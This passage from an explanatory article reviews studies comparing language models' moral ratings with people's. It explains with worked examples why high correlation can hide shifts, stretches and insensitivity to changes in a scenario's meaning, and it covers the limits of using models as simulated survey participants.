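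| Model | Agreement on originals | Consequences | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 13 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 of 20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 of 20 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 7 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small model from 2023, agreed with the volunteers on barely a third of the original dilemmas, but its reactions to consequences and suffering matched theirs more closely than any other model's in the table. The main text describes agreement and sensitivity as "largely detached", while the appendix more cautiously describes them as partly separate but often occurring together.

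The cautious version is better because the human data are too thin to support a stronger claim. About 33 volunteers saw each version of a dilemma, so chance alone would give the measured shifts a standard deviation (SD) of roughly 11 or 12 points across dilemmas. The published effect sizes imply that the human shifts after added consequences had an SD of about 11. The ranking of dilemmas that models had to match may therefore be mostly noise, at least for that variation. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 15 in the table do.

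Most of the volunteers were Europeans under 35, who may differ from other people in how much they would do for their family. Even so, a much larger sample of similar volunteers would improve this comparison more than a perfectly representative sample of 132. Researchers need enough people to measure the size of each shift before they can ask whether it holds in the wider population.

That question matters in practice if developers start to adjust models' reactions. The same study found that adding or subtracting a pattern in the internal activity of one small Llama model could strengthen or remove the shifts, though this lowered its scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. A developer who used this method to make a model's reactions more human would have to choose which people it should resemble.

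### Simulated participants in real experiments

Some researchers ask models to predict how other people would answer, which could spare them the cost of an experiment. Hewitt and colleagues did this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), using experiments on nationally representative samples. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reviews work of this kind and reports that simulations can get the direction and ranking of effects right while inflating their size. Researchers could correct for this by estimating the inflation factor from past experiments and dividing by it, but only if the factor is the same across experiments.

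Li and Ji's April 2026 study tests whether a model that predicts people's answers well also predicts effects well. It uses an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, who each received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change or were in a control group. Three models received each participant's profile, including details such as age, country, education and politics, along with any message the participant had read. The models then predicted the participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and performance on a task that could lead to up to eight trees being planted.

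| Average error, in points out of 100 | Three models | Two regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 and 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The regressions are simple statistical models fitted to participants' real answers. The language models' average error on individual answers was only 1.07 times the regressions' error, but their error on treatment effects was 2.10 times as large. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, so knowing how well a model predicted Chileans' answers would be almost no help in judging how well it predicted the messages' effects in Chile.

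The first ratio is so close to 1 because most of the error in predicting individuals comes from differences between people that no short profile could capture. Suppose people with the same profile vary along a bell curve, which gives a method an average error of 23 points. If the method then overestimates a message's effect by 9 points, its average error on people who read the message rises only to about 24, so a serious mistake about the effect can be hard to detect from the average error.

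The regressions may have succeeded largely by avoiding large predictions. Each condition had about 80 people per country on average, so the observed effects contain a lot of chance variation. By a rough calculation, even a perfect forecast of the true effects would miss the observed ones by nearly 4 points on average, and if the true effects were only about 2 points, a forecast of no effect would do almost as well. The same chance variation weakens any correlation between the two errors across countries, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger than 0.10.

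Li and Ji found that the prompt that best predicts individual answers can make estimates of treatment effects worse. They compared several prompts, using only the control group to choose among them, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The prompt that best predicted individual answers showed the model six real answers from similar participants. In the full experiment, it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine comparisons, and for Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt told the model to reason from the person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation. It improved the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons but did not consistently improve predictions of individual answers, so a researcher choosing by those predictions would have picked the wrong prompt.

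The models did worst on tree planting, apparently in part because they overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. Belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o Mini's predictions and 0.75 in its predictions under the prompt about values. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted effects on tree planting followed no clear pattern.

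Two further experiments, with 20,785 people in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between how realistic a model's answers were and how accurately it estimated effects. However, all three experiments concern climate change, and they used small, cheap models (GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) that were far from the strongest available in 2026. Stronger models might estimate the effects better. Rating a moral story is also more like stating a belief than planting trees, and the models' errors on belief were smaller. But the mismatch between the two kinds of accuracy also appeared for belief, so a model that reproduces people's average rating of the mine story would still need a separate test of whether its rating falls by 1.2 points when the story is changed so that the death is intended.

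## Correlation and absolute agreement between model and human moral ratings

Researchers who compare a model's moral ratings with people's often report a correlation, which measures whether the two rise and fall together across a set of scenarios. A correlation near 1 is not enough to show that the model judges as people do, because its ratings can still be far from people's and may not change when the meaning of a scenario changes.

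### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 464 moral scenarios from five earlier papers. The acts included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. Given 16 other scenarios as examples, the model rated each act from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In the one dataset that allowed comparison by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group.

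Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and described exceptions to it. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suggested using models to try out ideas and questions, and giving the models' answers only a little weight as evidence about people.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, accepted giving models' answers a little weight but rejected any larger role. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new story, researchers cannot tell whether people would agree with it or the model has misread the story. They have to ask people, even if the model's ratings correlated highly with human ratings on earlier stories.

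In a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4o, by comparing the models' predictions for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

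The models also gave the same score to situations that people saw as very different. One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. Part of this difference arises because an average over many people can take almost any value, while one person choosing whole numbers on a nine-point scale can use at most nine. A fairer comparison would count how many different scores a typical participant used.

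### Shifts and stretches

The correlation between a model's ratings *m* and people's average ratings *h* is

r = Cov(m, h) / (SD(m) × SD(h)).

Adding a constant to all the model's ratings, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change their correlation with the human ratings. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two SDs. Adding 2 to every model rating changes neither the covariance nor the SDs, and doubling every model rating doubles both the covariance and the product of the SDs.

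The average absolute error, mean |m − h|, does change. So does the concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989:

concordance = 2 Cov(m, h) / [Var(m) + Var(h) + (mean of m − mean of h)²].

Concordance is 1 only if every rating matches. In a fictional example, people and two models rate five acts from 1 to 9.

| | Ratings | Correlation with people | Average error | Concordance |
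|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | | | |
| Model A | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Model A's ratings are a stretched version of people's ratings, and Model B's are a shifted version. The variance is 2 for people, 8 for A and 2 for B, and the covariance with people is 4 for A and 2 for B. The squared difference from people's mean rating is 0 for A and 4 for B. Concordance is therefore (2 × 4) / (8 + 2 + 0) = 0.8 for A and (2 × 2) / (2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5 for B.

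Suppose that a second human sample rates every act 2 points higher than the first. Model B matches this sample exactly, with an error of 0 and a concordance of 1. Model A's error rises to 2 and its concordance falls to 0.57. Both correlations are still 1. A shift of only 0.7 points would be enough to give B the smaller average error.

Martin Bland and Douglas Altman warned medical researchers against using correlation to measure agreement in their 1986 paper, *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. Their example was skinfold calipers, which pinch a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. These readings correlate perfectly with half their values, but the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable.

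The same problem can change which of two real models scores better. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict, on a scale from 0 to 9, how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as crying on a bus. GPT-5's predictions correlated slightly better with people's average ratings than the older GPT-4.5's did (about 0.95 against 0.94), but their average error was larger (0.81 points against 0.68). GPT-5's predictions probably followed the pattern of people's ratings more closely but were shifted or stretched in a way that GPT-4.5's were not.

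Only a small part of GPT-4.5's error can come from chance variation in the human averages. About 40 Prolific participants rated each combination, and the typical standard error of their average was 0.32 points, so a perfect prediction of the average rating among all such participants would still miss the observed averages by about a quarter of a point.

Every model Strimling and colleagues tested came closer to the average rating than at least 96 percent of the individual participants did. This comparison favors the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who thinks it is fine to sing on a bus, and knows that most people disagree, can differ from the average without being mistaken.

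### Cruel and kind acts in one test

Correlation also depends on how much the scenarios differ. Suppose a model misses people's average rating of each scenario by a random amount with an SD of 1 point. If people's averages have an SD of 3 points across a set of atrocities and kindnesses, the correlation will be about 3 / √(3² + 1²) = 0.95. If the set contains only minor wrongs, and people's averages have an SD of 0.5, the correlation will be about 0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45, even though the model is just as accurate.

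*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reused 30 scenarios from Dillion and colleagues, 14 about bad acts and 16 about good ones. People on Prolific and several models rated each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The next table compares GPT-4o-mini's ratings with people's, using the published average for each act.

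| Acts | Correlation | Average error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 14 bad acts | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| 16 good acts | −0.09 | 0.70 | −0.03 |

The model separated good acts from bad ones perfectly, but it was much worse at telling which bad acts people thought were worst, and its ratings of the good acts were unrelated to people's. The correlations within each group are imprecise because each group had so few acts. The overall correlation of 0.99 is not evidence of agreement within the groups, because about 98 percent of the variance in people's average ratings comes from the difference between the two groups. A program that gave one fixed score to every good act and another to every bad act would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people.

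Concordance has the same problem, because it also compares the model's errors with the spread of the ratings. It was 0.96 for the whole set and close to zero within each group. The average error changed much less and is easier to interpret, since it is in points on the scale.

GPT-3.5's correlations above 0.93 with every gender and age group are poor evidence that it doesn't matter who supplies the ratings. Almost everyone rates saving a life as morally better than stealing a parking space, and agreement on such clear cases raises the correlations. Two groups could therefore disagree considerably about lying, loyalty or sex and still both correlate highly with the model.

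A narrow range can also make a good match look poor. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model and 16 human experts scored answers from 1 to 5. The model was usually within a point of the experts' average. But nearly all the scores on some qualities were close to 5, which left too little variation to rank the answers reliably. The average rank correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. When nearly all scores are high, it is also easy to be within a point of the average.

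### Contrasts between whole scenarios

A correlation is built from differences between scenarios. For any two scenarios *j* and *k*, multiply the difference between people's ratings by the difference between the model's. Half the average of these products, over every way of picking *j* and *k* (including the same scenario twice), is the covariance:

Cov(m, h) = ½ × mean of (m_j − m_k)(h_j − h_k).

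A correlation depends on how the ratings of different acts differ from each other, so it doesn't change when a constant is added to every human rating. That was the test for sorting evaluations. Pairs of acts with the largest differences in ratings contribute most, so comparisons of a cruel act with a kind one can outweigh comparisons of two cruel acts.

The scenarios being compared differ in many ways at once. Shaking a baby and helping a neighbour paint a house differ in the harm, the victim, the motive and almost every word. A model could rank them correctly just because "shook a crying baby" usually appears in text about terrible things. A high correlation across scenarios therefore cannot replace an experiment that changes one detail of a story.

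### Shave and shame

Schröder and colleagues ran such an experiment on their 30 scenarios. They rewrote each one so that the words stayed nearly the same but the meaning changed, sometimes by altering a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 Prolific participants to rate either the original or the reworded acts, and told them that any strange wording was not an error. The models got the same instructions.

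| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shave" for "shame" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" for "wrongfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | running the course instead | −2.51 to 1.22 | −3.80 to −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats instead of cats | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

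The rewording changed people's mean rating of an act by an average of 2.20 points. It changed GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, changed by 1.25 points, hardly more than ordinary Llama's.

All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original acts, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded acts. Some decline was likely because people's average ratings varied less across the reworded acts, with an SD of 1.3 points instead of 2.9. But by a rough calculation, the narrower range alone would have lowered GPT-4o-mini's correlation only from 0.99 to about 0.95, and it fell to 0.53. Its average error rose from 0.89 to 2.78 points.

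Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. This fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings shifted for the rats but not for the shave. It is less convincing for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings shifted more than half as much as people's did. The models were already small or old in 2025, so the experiment shows little about the strongest models of late 2026, which may interpret such sentences more accurately.

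People may have misread some sentences too. They gave a positive average rating (1.76) to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, and their answers varied widely. If some misread "into" as "across", more attentive participants would have reacted more strongly to the change in wording, and the gap between people and GPT-4o-mini would have been larger.

A different human sample is unlikely to reverse the main result. People's average shift would have to be less than a fifth of what it was on Prolific to be as small as GPT-4o-mini's. Some effects in earlier comparisons of crowdworkers with national samples did differ by that much, but hardly any population would be as outraged by a shave as by a humiliation. The result agrees with the finding in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* that agreement on a dilemma and sensitivity to its context are partly separate.

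### The same ranking for different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with people who had read about a doctor named Bauer, whose colleague has billed a health insurer for treatment that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or a newspaper. Each person read one version, then rated Bauer's character and possible motives on six-point scales.

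The models' average ratings of Bauer's character in the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in one human sample and 0.75 to 0.94 in another. Wu and Dreher warn against relying on these figures, because each is based on only four pairs of averages. Four pairs of unrelated random numbers would correlate above 0.9 about one time in 20. One small Llama model had a correlation of 0.92 with the first sample even though it rated Bauer's character almost the same for keeping quiet (4.09) and for going to the newspaper (4.08).

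The differences between versions are more informative. The next table gives the change in average rating when Bauer reports the fraud in any way instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the first sample (125 people).

| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | 1.23 | 0.62 to 2.61 |
| Acting from duty | 2.55 | 0.62 to 4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | 0.65 to 3.52 |
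| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | 0.66 | −0.38 to 0.49 |

People and models both rated Bauer more favourably for reporting the fraud. But people did not see the report as a sign of wanting to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards the colleague. Every model's helpfulness ratings rose, and no model's hostility ratings rose as much as people's. Rescaling a model's ratings could not remove the difference in helpfulness, because the human change was practically zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for that change is −0.50 to 0.48, so the smallest model effect, 0.65, might not differ much from the human one, but the largest clearly does.

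People who thought Bauer wanted to harm the colleague rated Bauer's character lower. This relationship was weaker or absent in four of the five models. Ceiling effects may explain some of the difference, because the models gave the top score much more often than people did, and ratings that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with other ratings.

The first human sample was recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, and 78 percent were women. The second sample of 742 people came from an online panel and was 16 years older on average. The two samples read slightly different wordings, so any difference in their ratings could come from the wording or the people. Yet their ratings of helpfulness and hostility did not differ reliably, and their ratings of duty differed by only 0.34 points. The models' ratings typically differed from people's by 1.1 to 1.4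 points in both comparisons. The conclusion therefore changed little with the older panel, though a sample of the whole population could still differ from both.

### When correlation is the better measure

Correlation is still useful when a system only has to put acts in order. A company that receives 10,000 complaints a day and can investigate 100 needs a model that ranks the most serious ones first, and it doesn't matter if the model scores them all 2 points too high. Rank correlation is a sensible test of such a model if researchers calculate it on complaints like the ones it will sort. Including acts of heroism in the set would make the test too easy.

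Correlation is also useful when researchers doubt the overall level of the human ratings. If crowdworkers are half a point more lenient than the public about everything, a model that matches the public exactly will have an average error of half a point against the crowdworkers. But its correlation with them will be 1, the same as its correlation with the public. This is a strong argument for correlation in a field where most human ratings come from crowdworkers.

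The argument fails if the crowdworkers are lenient about only some acts. In an earlier fictional example, the public rated a white lie 5.0, a mercy killing 4.4 and a theft 2.2, while crowdworkers rated them 5.0, 5.4 and 2.2. A model that matched the public exactly would correlate with the crowdworkers at 0.95. The correlation is below 1 because the crowdworkers overrated the mercy killing, but it is still high because both groups rated the theft far below the other two acts. It doesn't show that the two samples disagree about whether the mercy killing or the lie is more acceptable.

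Opinions can also change on one question and not on others. Harding and colleagues point to the rapid change in American attitudes to gay and transgender people in the 2000s, and note that a model's training text reflects opinion over a fixed past period. A model's ratings could be ten years out of date on one such subject and still correlate very highly with human ratings across hundreds of scenarios.

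A stretch is harder to interpret than a shift, because it may come from the human ratings rather than the model. Suppose 70 percent of participants rate an act −4 and the other 30 percent answer at random, with an average of 0. The human average is then −2.8, so a model that agrees with the attentive participants looks 1.2 points too harsh. For the same reason, it will look too generous about good acts. A less attentive sample would therefore make any model look more extreme. Grizzard and colleagues found this pattern, but carelessness may not be the cause, because honest disagreement also pulls averages towards the middle.

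Researchers can report the components of these measures rather than choose between them. Concordance is the correlation multiplied by an accuracy factor, as *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* sets out, and that factor depends only on the gap between the two averages and on the two SDs. Across the 30 original acts, GPT-4o-mini's average rating was within 0.15 points of people's, but its ratings had a 31 percent larger SD. The mismatch on those acts was therefore mostly in the spread of the ratings, and a human sample that was more lenient overall would not have fixed it.

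Plotting the difference between the two ratings against their average shows where the errors are. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* uses such a plot to show that a rater scores low cases too high and high cases too low, despite a rank correlation of 0.94. For moral ratings, the same plot would show whether a model's errors are spread across all the acts or concentrated on a few contested ones.

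Absolute agreement matters when a system acts on a threshold. Suppose an assistant refuses to help with anything it rates below 4 out of 9. If it used Model B's ratings, it would help with the act that people rated 3, because Model B rates it 5. Even a perfect correlation would not reveal this difference. But if the second human sample is the one that resembles the public, the public also rates the act 5, and most people would support the assistant's decision. Its developers would need ratings from a population sample before changing the threshold.
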